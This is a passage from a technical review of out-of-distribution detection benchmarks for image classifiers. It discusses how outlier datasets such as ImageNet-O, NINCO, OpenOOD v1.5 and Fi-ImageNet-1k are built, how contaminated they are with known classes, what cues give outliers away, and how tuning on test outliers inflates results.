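The selection also puts MSP at a disadvantage, because it used the ResNet-50's MSP score as the measure of confidence. If a new score beats MSP on ImageNet-O, part of its lead may come from this selection. The problem is worst when the test classifier is also a ResNet-50, as in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022).

### Difficulty levels for each classifier

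Galil and colleagues responded by building a separate test for every combination of classifier and confidence score. They call the task class-out-of-distribution detection, or C-OOD. The procedure for an ImageNet classifier is:

1. Take ImageNet-21K and remove the known classes, their WordNet ancestors and descendants, and classes that usually appear in the same picture as a known one (such as pool tables with pool balls).
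2. Draw 200 images from each remaining class. Set 150 aside for estimating difficulty and 50 for testing.
3. Average the confidence score over the 150 images. The higher the average, the harder it is to detect the class.
4. Sort the classes by this average and form groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
5. Pick the groups at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile of difficulty. This gives levels 0 to 10, each of which uses only the test images.

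The evaluator chooses whole classes and tests on separate images, so an image can't enter the test just because it happened to get a high score.

Detection falls to near chance at level 10 for all 525 classifiers. Most classes appear at every level for at least one classifier, so difficulty depends heavily on the classifier. A few classes are exceptions, such as the viceroy, a butterfly that closely resembles the monarch, which is a known class. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

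Averaging over the levels would also hide some effects. With one large vision transformer, replacing MSP with ODIN raised the AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10. For some other classifiers, ODIN made detection worse. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped most at the easy levels, but the anomalies also come from ImageNet-21K, so part of that benefit may be due to familiarity with them.

A weakness of C-OOD is that it tests different classifiers on different images at the same level. Comparing two classifiers at level 10 shows how each does on its own worst classes, which is useful for judging worst-case performance. Finding out which would do better on a particular collection of outlier images requires testing both on that collection.

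### From CIFAR to ImageNet

According to Yang and colleagues, early tests mostly used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and MNIST, which have tiny images and few classes. Detectors that do well in these tests can behave quite differently on datasets with larger images and more classes.

Two papers from 2019 moved towards larger tests. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, used classifiers with hundreds of classes and contributed Species, a set of photographs of living things. The other paper, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, introduced ImageNet-O, which they believed was the first anomaly dataset made for ImageNet classifiers.

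The suite that became widely used came from Huang and Li's 2021 paper on a detector called MOS. It uses ImageNet-1K for the known classes and iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures for the anomalies. A year later, *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* described this choice as the setting of existing research. ImageNet-1K has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, but the anomalies still came from existing datasets in other domains. Zhang and colleagues classify most of the outlier datasets in the literature as far outliers.

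### OpenOOD v1.5 and its near and far groups

OpenOOD v1.5 has four standard benchmarks, and each includes both kinds of outlier:

| Known classes | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
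| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-200 uses 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and takes less compute to run. OpenImage-O is a varied selection from Open Images, another large photograph collection. Every near group contains one dataset from the same source as the known images.

For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues grouped the outlier datasets by content. The near outliers show individual objects, as CIFAR does, and the far ones show digits, patterns or scenes. They found this impractical for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so diverse that almost anything resembles one of them. So they grouped those datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, calling the harder ones near and the easier ones far.

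Zhang and colleagues cite the large gap in AUROC between the two groups as evidence that the groups differ in difficulty, but this is circular because they had sorted the datasets by difficulty. For the same reason, the ImageNet results can't show that anomalies resembling the known classes are harder to detect, though the CIFAR results can, at least for those datasets.

Readers may also take "near" to mean more than it does. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) describes near outliers as semantically or visually closer to the known classes. *AOE* (2026) associates near outliers with semantic shift and far ones with stronger covariate shift. Neither description was the criterion for the ImageNet groups.

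Measured difficulty also changes with the classifier and with errors in the dataset. Rozumnyi and colleagues found NINCO harder than Textures for ResNet-50 (an FPR95 of 59% against 34%). For EVA02-L, Textures was harder (21% against 17%), so the two would swap groups by this measure. The likely cause is that some Textures images show known classes, because the rate on a cleaned sample of Textures was under 10%. Grouping by difficulty would therefore place a dataset with many mislabelled images among the near outliers.

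Nearness can also be measured without using the classifier under test. Yang and colleagues measured each anomaly's distance from the closest ImageNet image in the features of a network trained without labels on a different photograph collection. Anomalies that were further away were generally easier to detect. Because the distances were measured independently, this relation between nearness and difficulty is a finding.

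### How much the choice changes the results

The main OpenOOD v1.5 results date from 2023–24. This table shows the AUROC, in per cent, of four detectors. ASH removes most activations and adjusts the rest.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 83.34 | 90.13 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
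| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 81.87 | 92.31 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 82.38 | 93.90 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 | 92.96 | 81.57 | 93.16 | 71.10 | 90.18 |

On ImageNet-1K, ASH beats MSP by more than 10 points on far outliers but by only 2 on near ones. Both comparisons use the same classifier (a ResNet-50) and the same ID images, so the difference comes from the outliers alone. A paper that tested only on far outliers would report only the larger improvement.

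On CIFAR-10, ASH is almost 13 points behind MSP on near outliers. The choice of outliers may contribute to this gap, but the network, the image size and the number of classes also differ from those of ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-200 has the same outlier datasets as ImageNet-1K, and ASH trails MSP by a point on its near outliers, which suggests that the classifier and its label list matter too.

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 network designs and likewise found that recent detectors improve very little on MSP when the anomalies are the new classes in ImageNet-OOD.

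### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

OpenOOD's public leaderboard accepts new entries, so the table above is a dated snapshot, but researchers still use its numbers as a reference. The MSP results on CIFAR-10 in *AOE* match those of Zhang and colleagues to the second decimal, including the standard deviations, so they probably come from the older table rather than new training runs.

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) recomputed the baselines for ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50. On near outliers, the AUROC for four methods was within 0.02 points of the published values. On far outliers, the results differed by 0.13 to 1.30 points. The paper suggests that its far datasets may not contain exactly the same images as the published benchmark's. If so, a new detector that beats the published far average by one point may only have been tested on slightly easier images.

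Genç and colleagues used the three smaller benchmarks to ask whether the training objective matters. They trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability for the correct class, and with three alternatives:

- Prototype loss pulls each image's features towards a central point for its class.
- Triplet loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes away.
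- Average precision loss trains the network to rank images of a class above all others.

Across five training runs for each combination, cross-entropy gave the most consistent AUROC on near and far outliers, though the other training objectives were competitive in some settings. The objectives used different confidence scores, such as the distance to the nearest training image for triplet loss. Genç and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore compares pairs of objective and score. It also doesn't cover ImageNet-1K.

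ASH's lead hasn't carried over to newer classifiers and harder anomalies. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that methods that reshape activations or weights were the weakest group on their dataset. With EVA02-L, a variant of ASH had an AUROC of 65.4%, compared with 74.4% for MSP, and it was slightly behind MSP even with ResNet-50. Detectors from the Mahalanobis family had the lowest FPR95 for six of the eight classifiers, although the original Mahalanobis detector was among the worst on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5.

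CLIP-based detectors have little room left to improve on the easy datasets. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 100% for CIFAR-10 against MNIST and 91.8% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. With ImageNet-1K as the known classes, its detector scores 96.7% on Textures and 84.2% on NINCO.

Noda and colleagues compared nine CLIP-based detectors. On OpenOOD's far outliers for ImageNet they all scored between 90% and 95%, but on the near outliers they ranged from 60% to 83%. The order changed as well. NegLabel, which also compares each picture with a long list of unrelated words, came first on far outliers, third on near ones and eighth on ImageNet-X. NegPrompt, which learns its negative descriptions from a few example images, came fifth, second and first. (Noda and colleagues pooled the images within each group, so nine tenths of their near outliers come from SSB-hard.)

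They also tried wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with half of the 182 classes held out. NegLabel was the best of the nine on these photographs, and NegPrompt was the worst. The test also includes new camera locations, so unfamiliar species may not be the only reason for the change. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a detector for wildlife cameras based on its ImageNet results.

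### Criteria for an evaluator

Suppose someone wants to test the dog-breed classifier before releasing it as a phone app. The evidence above suggests the following:

- Start with the foreign pictures that users will plausibly send, such as unlisted breeds, wolves, foxes, cats and lawns with no animal on them. Noda and colleagues do something similar with their wildlife cameras by counting pictures without an animal as anomalies.
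- Use at least one outlier dataset from the same source as the known images and one from elsewhere. A detector that does well only on the second may be reacting to the source of the pictures.
- Group the outliers by content, or by distance in the features of an unrelated network. If measured difficulty is the only practical basis, call the groups "hard" and "easy" and name the classifier and detectors that defined them.
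- Don't select images with a classifier or score that is part of the comparison. A close relative of the selecting classifier may share its mistakes, so an unrelated one is safer.
- Find out what each classifier saw in pretraining. SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD are poor tests of novelty for a network that has trained on ImageNet-21K.
- Add one of the OpenOOD benchmarks if readers will want to compare the results with other papers.
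- Fix the list before looking at any results. With this many datasets to choose from, it is easy to find a few on which a favourite detector wins.

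## Checking outlier datasets for known classes and giveaway cues

An outlier dataset can give misleading results because of two faults, and many datasets have both. Some of its images may show a known class, so correctly accepting them counts as an error and detectors look worse than they are. Its images may also differ from the known images in resolution, source or style. A detector can then reject them using those differences, without recognising anything new, and look better than it is.

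### The arithmetic of contamination

Suppose that 20% of an outlier dataset really shows known classes. A perfect detector rejects every true anomaly. With its threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, it also accepts about 95% of the wrongly included ones. Its FPR95 (with ID images as positive) is therefore 0.95 × 20% = 19%, although it hasn't missed a single anomaly. More generally, if a share $q$ of the dataset shows known classes, the detector accepts a share $a$ of those images, and its error rate on the real anomalies is $F$, then

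$$\text{measured FPR95} = q\,a + (1-q)\,F$$

Wrongly included images also lower AUROC. They outscore a random ID image about half the time, so if they make up 20% of the outlier dataset, a perfect detector gets 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%.

Contamination can change the rankings because $a$ differs between detectors, and better ones tend to have a higher $a$. For example, a detector A that accepts 10% of real anomalies and 80% of the wrongly included images is better on both counts than a detector B that accepts 15% and 40%. But with 20% contamination, A's measured FPR95 is 24% and B's is 20%, so B ranks higher.

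*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) shows real outlier images that contain known classes, so a model is penalised for recognising them. One is a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognises the pole with high confidence, which the benchmark counts as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 recognises nothing and is marked correct for rejecting the image. Another photograph shows a flying fox, which is not a known class, but there are oranges in the background, and "orange" is a known class. The transformer predicts "orange" and is marked wrong. The ResNet-50 predicts "squirrel monkey", but with such low confidence that it is marked correct.

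Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as an anomaly only if no known class appears anywhere in it, even in the background. This definition is a choice, because whether an image should be flagged can depend on what the detector is for. Someone collecting new classes would want the picture of a flying fox with an orange flagged, whereas someone who only wants to avoid wrong answers could accept "orange". Leaving such pictures out is the fairest way to score a detector, but then the test won't cover some images that detectors will meet in use. For example, a phone app for dog breeds will receive photographs of a wolf-like animal with a beagle behind it.

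### How contaminated the popular datasets are

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common outlier datasets for ImageNet-1K and counted those that contained a known class. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample. They also released the clean images from these samples, which Rozumnyi and colleagues later used to compare full and cleaned datasets. The FPR95 columns below are for the EVA02-L classifier, and each cell shows the result for whichever of 21 detectors did best there.

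| Outlier dataset | Images showing a known class | FPR95, full dataset | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| C-OOD | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| IN1k-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
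| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Some of the contamination comes from whole classes in the outlier dataset that overlap with known ones. Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has "hay". The fungi, the largest group in Species, largely coincide with the ImageNet class "mushroom". The rest comes from known objects that happen to appear in an image, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky, a plate next to a table knife, or the zebras often shown in the "striped" pictures in Textures.

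Comparing class names catches only some of the overlap with known classes. An earlier clean-up of Textures removed four overlapping categories, such as "honeycombed", but about 20% of the remaining images still showed a known class. C-OOD left out the known classes' relatives in WordNet, but 38% of its images still showed a known class. One reason is that WordNet's hierarchy has gaps. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, but its pictures mostly show German shepherds.

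The table also shows that the simple calculation overstates the harm to current detectors. A perfect detector would have an FPR95 of 57% on Places, but EVA02-L has 25%, which is only possible if it rejects many pictures of known classes. For Textures and ImageNet-O, the same detector was best before and after cleaning, so the formula gives a rough value for $a$: about 55% for Textures and 40% for ImageNet-O. Both values are far below 95%, presumably because many of the known objects are small, partly hidden or in the background. As classifiers get better at recognising such objects, $a$ will rise, and so will their measured error on these datasets.

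Cleaning also changes which datasets look hard. SSB-easy is the fourth hardest of the eleven datasets before cleaning but only the eighth hardest after, because most of its apparent difficulty came from images containing known classes. The cleaned samples are small (151 images for SSB-easy), so differences of a few points between them mean little.

OpenOOD v1.5 only partly removes known classes from its outlier datasets. For its CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. For ImageNet, the near-outlier average gives equal weight to the carefully checked NINCO and to SSB-hard, where two in five images show a known class.

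### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody can build an outlier dataset that is both clean and challenging without looking at the images, because a program able to do the filtering would already have solved the problem that the dataset is meant to pose. Their own dataset, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They built it as follows:

1. Choose candidate classes that are varied, difficult and outside the ImageNet-1K label list. More than half came from Species, and others came from collections of food, indoor objects and scenes, or from the web.
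2. Check each candidate against WordNet definitions, the iNaturalist taxonomy and Wikipedia. An image can't count as an anomaly if it fits any of the words in a known class's label. The Sumatran orangutan is therefore out, because the label includes "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species. The northern elephant seal is allowed, because it isn't a sea lion.
3. Look at every image and remove those in which a known object is even partly visible, along with any doubtful cases. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the screen showed a vision transformer's top five guesses beside each picture.
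4. Remove images in which the new class itself isn't visible, such as photographs of animal tracks.

The third step may slightly favour vision transformers. If the reviewers overlooked a known object, it was more likely to be one that the transformer had also missed. A similar network would then tend to reject the image as an outlier and be scored as correct. The effect is probably small because the reviewers checked every image by hand.

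Because NINCO has named classes, an evaluator can see which ones a detector fails on. The best combination in the paper, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis detector, averages an FPR95 of 27.5% over the 64 classes. But it accepts 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often takes for sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confuses with bagels. It accepts only 8% of long-tailed silverfish, while a ConvNeXt classifier with the same detector accepts 92%.

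Switching to NINCO changed several rankings. For that transformer, Mahalanobis replaced ViM (a detector that combines logits with features) as the best method, and a variant called relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth to second. With MSP as the detector, a ConvNeXt overtook the CLIP-pretrained transformers that had led on the older datasets. We can't attribute all of these changes to contamination, because NINCO also contains different classes from the older datasets.

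Cleaning a dataset and retesting the same detectors gives better evidence. On Species, removing the known classes lowered a vision transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 points with MSP and 33.2 points with Mahalanobis. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore made the Mahalanobis detector's lead over MSP look smaller than it was. More than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors on Species were pictures that contained a known class.

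### Unit tests with synthetic images

NINCO comes with 17 sets of simple artificial images, including plain black, white and grey images and various kinds of noise. Each set has 400 images, with sizes and file formats copied from random ImageNet images. Bitterwolf and colleagues call these sets unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on their code. They suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images, and reporting the number of failed tests separately from the main score. A covered or broken camera produces black images, but a 100% error on them would hardly change an average over dozens of classes.

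Many detectors that do well on photographs fail these tests. With a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, Mahalanobis and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image. With the vision transformer, Mahalanobis rejected all of them, but ViM accepted all the white ones. MSP rejected all the plain images with both networks. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers.

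The tests are cheap, and nobody has to check them for hidden beagles. Passing them says nothing about wolves, of course.

### Cues that give the outliers away

An outlier dataset can be free of known classes and still be too easy to detect. The resized LSUN and TinyImageNet sets, long used as outliers for CIFAR classifiers, are the usual example. Researchers have to shrink larger photographs to match CIFAR's 32-pixel width, and the copies of these sets that circulated are known to contain artefacts from careless shrinking.

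The method used to shrink an image can leave a trace in its pixels. Suppose a row of twelve pixels, six black (0) followed by six white (100), is reduced to three. One program averages each group of four, which gives 0, 50, 100. Another keeps only the first pixel of each group, which gives 0, 0, 100 and a more abrupt edge. The average squared jump between neighbouring pixels is 2,500 in the first version and 5,000 in the second. If the known images went through the first program and the outliers through the second, a score that measured only roughness could separate many of them, regardless of what they showed.

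A useful control for a CIFAR-10 classifier is to shrink large photographs of known classes, such as ships and frogs, with the same program that produced the outliers. A detector that recognises new classes should accept most of these pictures. If it rejects them about as often as the outliers, it is probably reacting to the shrinking.

Differences in source and style are harder to remove. Photographers on iNaturalist mostly take close-ups of a single organism, and food collections have their own typical framing and lighting. Yang and colleagues criticise NINCO and OpenImage-O for such differences. Both datasets went through manual checks, but not all of their images came through ImageNet's collection process, and a detector may exploit the difference. Some detectors do react to style. ViM, for instance, tends to give low scores to pictures that look like textures.

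The known-class images that an audit removes from a dataset such as Places can serve as ready-made controls, because they come from the same source as the remaining outliers. By the estimates above, EVA02-L accepts only about 40% to 55% of such images in ImageNet-O and Textures, perhaps because the known objects are hard to see or because the source itself lowers the scores. An evaluator could distinguish between these explanations by keeping only the controls in which the known object is large and clear.

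### How ImageNet-OOD was built

Yang and colleagues wanted outliers that look like ImageNet-1K in everything except their class, so they drew them from ImageNet-21K, which has the same collection process. The result has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Most of the work went into deciding which classes to leave out:

1. Remove the 1,000 known classes and everything above or below them in WordNet. "Frozen dessert" goes, for example, because its pictures may show ice cream.
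2. Remove every class under "organism". WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones, so it doesn't link "herbivore" with the known class "cattle", and pictures of cattle would have slipped through.
3. Remove classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as unusual examples of a known group, as with a cat shown to a classifier for dogs and vehicles.
4. Go through the remaining classes by hand and drop those that people can't tell from a known one.

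The first two removals left 5,074 candidate classes. Comparing each with all 1,000 known classes would have taken about five million comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore began with "sister" classes, which share a direct parent with a known class. For the microwave, these include the oven, the coffee maker and the hot plate. That left 2,874 candidates, each with an obvious known class to compare it with.

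The manual selection took 20 hours and revealed problems that no hierarchy would have shown. Violas and violins are virtually indistinguishable in photographs unless they are side by side, so the labellers may have mixed them up. "Aqualung" and "scuba diver" are far apart in WordNet because one is equipment and the other a person, but nearly all the pictures of both show a diver wearing an aqualung.

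The final review of individual images in ImageNet-OOD took six hours. If it covered every image, that is about 0.7 seconds each, or somewhat more if several people worked in parallel. A look that quick will catch a wrong main object but could easily miss a plate under the food or a pole by the road. Incidental contamination is therefore more likely in ImageNet-OOD than in NINCO.

### Anomalies inside ImageNet itself

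Rozumnyi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet-1K's own validation set are wrong. Usually a mislabelled image shows a different known class, which matters for measuring accuracy but not for detecting new classes. Sometimes it shows none of the 1,000 classes, so the benchmark counts an anomaly as an ID image.

A recent project called ReImageNet relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. It had marked 474 of them "no ImageNet-1k class" and the other 2,123 "uncertain". Rozumnyi and colleagues went through all of these to build Fi-ImageNet-1k. For each image, two annotators independently examined five kinds of evidence:

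- a description by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that takes images as well as text
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the picture
- the known classes that people often confuse with the original label

If the two annotators disagreed, a third joined them, and they kept the image only if all three agreed. To count as an anomaly, an image had to contain no known class and show something the annotators could name.

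| ReImageNet's mark | Verified anomaly | Contains a known class | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No ImageNet-1k class" | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| "Uncertain" | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Relying on a single round of labelling is risky. In the first row, 42% of the 474 images showed a known class, even though annotators had explicitly stated that none of them did.

The 655 anomalies make up 1.3% of the validation set, so they have little effect on ordinary benchmarks. A perfect detector would reject all of them, so a threshold that keeps 95% of the supposed ID images would accept 96.3% of the true ID images, which is slightly too lenient.

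### Results on Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers, each with 21 detectors, and eight vision-language models. They ran the vision-language models first with only the names of the known classes, then with a list of other names added. With the added list, an image that matches the other names better than the known classes gets a low score.

| System | Best FPR95 | Model |
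|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an ordinary detector | 64.4% | DINOv3 |
| Vision-language model, known names only | 71.8% | SigLIP 2, tied with an older SigLIP |
| Vision-language model with a list of other names | 51.2% | SigLIP 2 |
| The same, given the anomalies' true names | 6.0% | SigLIP 2 |

The abstract states that no combination of classifier and detector gets below 51%. That figure is from the third row, whose list combines WordNet words with near relatives of each known class suggested by GPT-5.4. The best result for classifiers in the usual sense is 64.4%. The 6.0% doesn't contradict the abstract, because nobody can supply the names of unknown classes in advance, and Rozumnyi and colleagues present it only as a lower bound.

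The abstract also describes the dataset as 3.8 times as challenging as NINCO. This is the ratio for EVA02-L, which has an FPR95 of 65.0% on the dataset and 16.9% on NINCO. ResNet-50 has an FPR95 of 80.2% on the dataset and 59.4% on NINCO, a ratio of about 1.4. The average over the eight classifiers gives a ratio of 2.5.

The gap between 51.2% and 6.0% is the most interesting result. SigLIP 2 can evidently tell a Denison barb from an electric ray when given the name "Denison barb", but it lacks a good list of the things that might appear in its images. However, the annotators kept only images they could name with the help of reverse image search and similar models, so the dataset favours anomalies that have a recognisable name.

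### What the dataset can't tell us

Fi-ImageNet-1k is small, which widens the margin of error. Its 655 images cover 522 different things, so an evaluator cannot examine failures by class as they can with NINCO.

The way the images were selected is a more serious limit. Every image got into ImageNet because people mistook it for one of the known classes, and just over half show a close relative of that class, such as another breed or a near-identical instrument. This makes the dataset a good stress test, but an FPR95 of 65% on it should not be read as the rate at which a deployed classifier would accept images from outside its known classes, since most such images are much less confusing.

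ImageNet's training labels presumably contain the same kind of mistake, because they came from the same collection effort. If some training images labelled "electric ray" actually show barbs, the classifier has learned to label barbs as electric rays and will do so confidently when it is shown new ones. Part of the measured error would then come from bad training labels, which no detector could be expected to fix. An evaluator could test this by searching the training set for pictures of the same 522 things.

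### An audit procedure

The following checks would take a few days for a handful of outlier datasets:

1. Write down what counts as a known class before looking at any images. Decide in advance about background objects, close relatives and pictures that nobody can identify.
2. Compare the class lists, including synonyms and the classes above and below each known one. Drop whole classes that overlap or that look the same in photographs.
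3. Draw at least 400 random images from each dataset and have two people check them independently. Show them the top guesses of several unrelated classifiers as a reminder of the label list. With 400 images, the estimated contamination has a margin of at most 5 points either way. If they find no known class at all, the true rate is very probably below 1%.
4. Separately, look at the outliers with the highest confidence scores, where wrongly included images tend to collect. Use them to find problem classes. Deleting only these images would erase the errors of the detector that ranked them and leave its competitors' errors in place.
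5. Report every result on both the full dataset and the cleaned sample. If the ranking changes, clean the whole dataset or replace it.
6. Compare image sizes, file formats, compression and sharpness between the known images and the outliers. Then run the detector on clear pictures of known classes from the outliers' source, processed in the same way.
7. Add a few unit tests, at least black, white and grey images, and report failures separately.
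8. Publish the list of removed images with the reasons, so that others can test on exactly the same ones.

### Clean labels, matched appearance and variety

None of the existing ImageNet datasets does well on everything an evaluator would want.

| Dataset | Cleanliness of labels | Source compared with ImageNet-1K | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | every image checked closely | mostly different | 64 classes |
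| ImageNet-OOD | classes checked closely, images quickly | same collection process | 637 classes, no organisms |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | several annotators per image | same validation set | 522 things, 655 images |
| SSB-hard | 42% show a known class | same collection process | 980 classes |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% show a known class | different | 110 plant species |

These aims conflict. ImageNet-21K has thousands of classes and its images look similar to those of the known classes, but its classes overlap with the known ones in ways that only people can sort out. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that between 20% and 53% of the images in the datasets drawn from it showed known classes. Close inspection solves that problem but is slow, so carefully checked datasets have fewer classes or fewer images.

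Inspection also makes a test easier, because reviewers discard images when they can't decide whether they show a known class, and these are often the images nearest the boundary of one. Reviewers discarded 980 images from Fi-ImageNet-1k for this reason, more than they kept. A detector is therefore likely to have a lower error rate on a cleaned dataset than on the near anomalies it would meet in use.

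For an ImageNet classifier, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD make a sensible pair because their weaknesses differ. If a new detector beats MSP on both, its advantage is unlikely to come from a difference in source or from leftover known classes. If it wins only on NINCO, the evaluator should run the known-class controls before crediting it with recognising new classes. The absence of organisms from ImageNet-OOD could also explain the difference, and testing NINCO's animals and plants separately from its other classes would help check this.

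## Keeping test outliers out of tuning and training

Even a clean outlier dataset can give an inflated result if someone used its contents, or similar data, to build the detector. This mainly happens when an evaluator chooses the detector's settings on the test outliers, trains the classifier on similar outliers, or starts from a network that saw the "unknown" classes during pretraining. The result may still be right for anomalies the detector was built to handle, but it is too optimistic for unexpected ones.

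### Tuning on the test outliers

Many detectors have tunable constants. ODIN has two: a temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, and the size of the change it makes to each image. Good values depend on the classifier. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* tuned one constant of a distance-based score on two ResNet-50 classifiers that differ only in their training recipe, and the best values were 0.076 and 0.007. An evaluator therefore can't just copy a published value, and usually needs some anomalies to tune on.

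Early papers tuned their detectors on outliers from the test set. In 2018, Liang and colleagues used outlier samples to choose ODIN's two constants. The same year, Lee and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distances at several layers of the network and fitted one weight per layer on known images and outliers, so their detector had different weights for each outlier dataset. Someone deploying it would have to know in advance which kind of outlier to expect, such as house numbers or landscapes. Zhang and colleagues list both papers among those that tuned on test samples, and warn that this gives overoptimistic results.

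OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate validation images for tuning. For the CIFAR benchmarks, these are 1,000 known-class images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes excluded from the test set. For ImageNet-1K, they are 5,000 known-class images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. The software tries each candidate setting, keeps the one with the best AUROC on the validation images, and uses it for the final test.

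The validation and test outliers share no classes, but some come from the same datasets, because the remaining images of Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O are used as test outliers. One of the six outlier datasets for CIFAR-100 and one of the five for ImageNet-1K are therefore not fully independent of the tuning.

Tuning on the test outliers is legitimate only when it gives competing methods an advantage. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* tuned four existing detectors this way, including ReAct and nearest neighbours, and its own untuned score still had a higher average AUROC. If a detector loses even with constants picked on the test data, better tuning wouldn't have changed the result.

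### Recognising the dataset instead of the novelty

A common safeguard is to split an outlier dataset in half, fit the detector on one half and test it on the other. This catches a detector that has memorised particular images, but not one that has learned to recognise the dataset, since both halves come from the same source.

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, a 2026 preprint, measures how much this matters. It fits each detector on half of the known-class images, tests it on the other half, and obtains its outliers under two protocols:

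- Within-dataset: fit on half of an outlier dataset and test on the other half.
- Hold-out: fit on halves of all the other outlier datasets, then test on the same images as before.

If $w(t)$ and $h(t)$ are the AUROCs on outlier dataset $t$ under the within-dataset and hold-out protocols, and there are $T$ datasets, then

$$\text{inflation} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} \big( w(t) - h(t) \big)$$

The results below are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over 11 ImageNet classifiers and six CIFAR-100 architectures. VarRatio, the untuned score, compares an image's distance from the nearest class average with the spread of its distances from all the class averages. Whitened features are rescaled so that known images vary equally in every direction around their class averages.

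| What the detector fits | ImageNet, within-dataset | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within-dataset | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Weights for all whitened features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

With weights for all the whitened features, the detector beats VarRatio on ImageNet by almost 10 points when tested on an outlier dataset it has seen, but by only 2.5 points on one it hasn't. On CIFAR-100, it beats VarRatio by almost 14 points on a seen dataset but trails it by 6 on an unseen one. At the threshold that keeps 95% of known images, the ImageNet detector accepts 5% of anomalies from a seen dataset and 35% from an unseen one. For CIFAR-100, the figures are 26% and 80%.

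The inflation depends heavily on whether the detector can identify which known class an anomaly resembles. Suppose the outlier dataset for a dog-breed classifier consists of wolves, whose features lie close to those of huskies. A detector that takes the distance to each breed as input and is trained on half of the wolf pictures can learn to reject anything near "husky". This helps it detect the wolves in the other half but not cars, and it may reject real huskies too.

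To test this explanation, the preprint gave the same fitting method an image's distances from all the class averages, once in a fixed class order and once sorted by size. Sorting keeps every number but hides which class it belongs to. Inflation fell for all 17 classifiers when the distances were sorted, from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100. The number of fitted parameters mattered less. Replacing the 13 weights with a network of 540,000 parameters raised the ImageNet inflation only from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the hold-out AUROC stayed at about 90%.

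For a weighted sum, there is a simple geometric account. Draw an arrow $\Delta_t$ from the average known image to the average image of outlier dataset $t$, and let $\theta_t$ be its angle to the average arrow for the other outlier datasets. A detector fitted on dataset $t$ can use the full length of $\Delta_t$ to separate it from the known images. One fitted on the other datasets can use only the part that points in their common direction, so it loses

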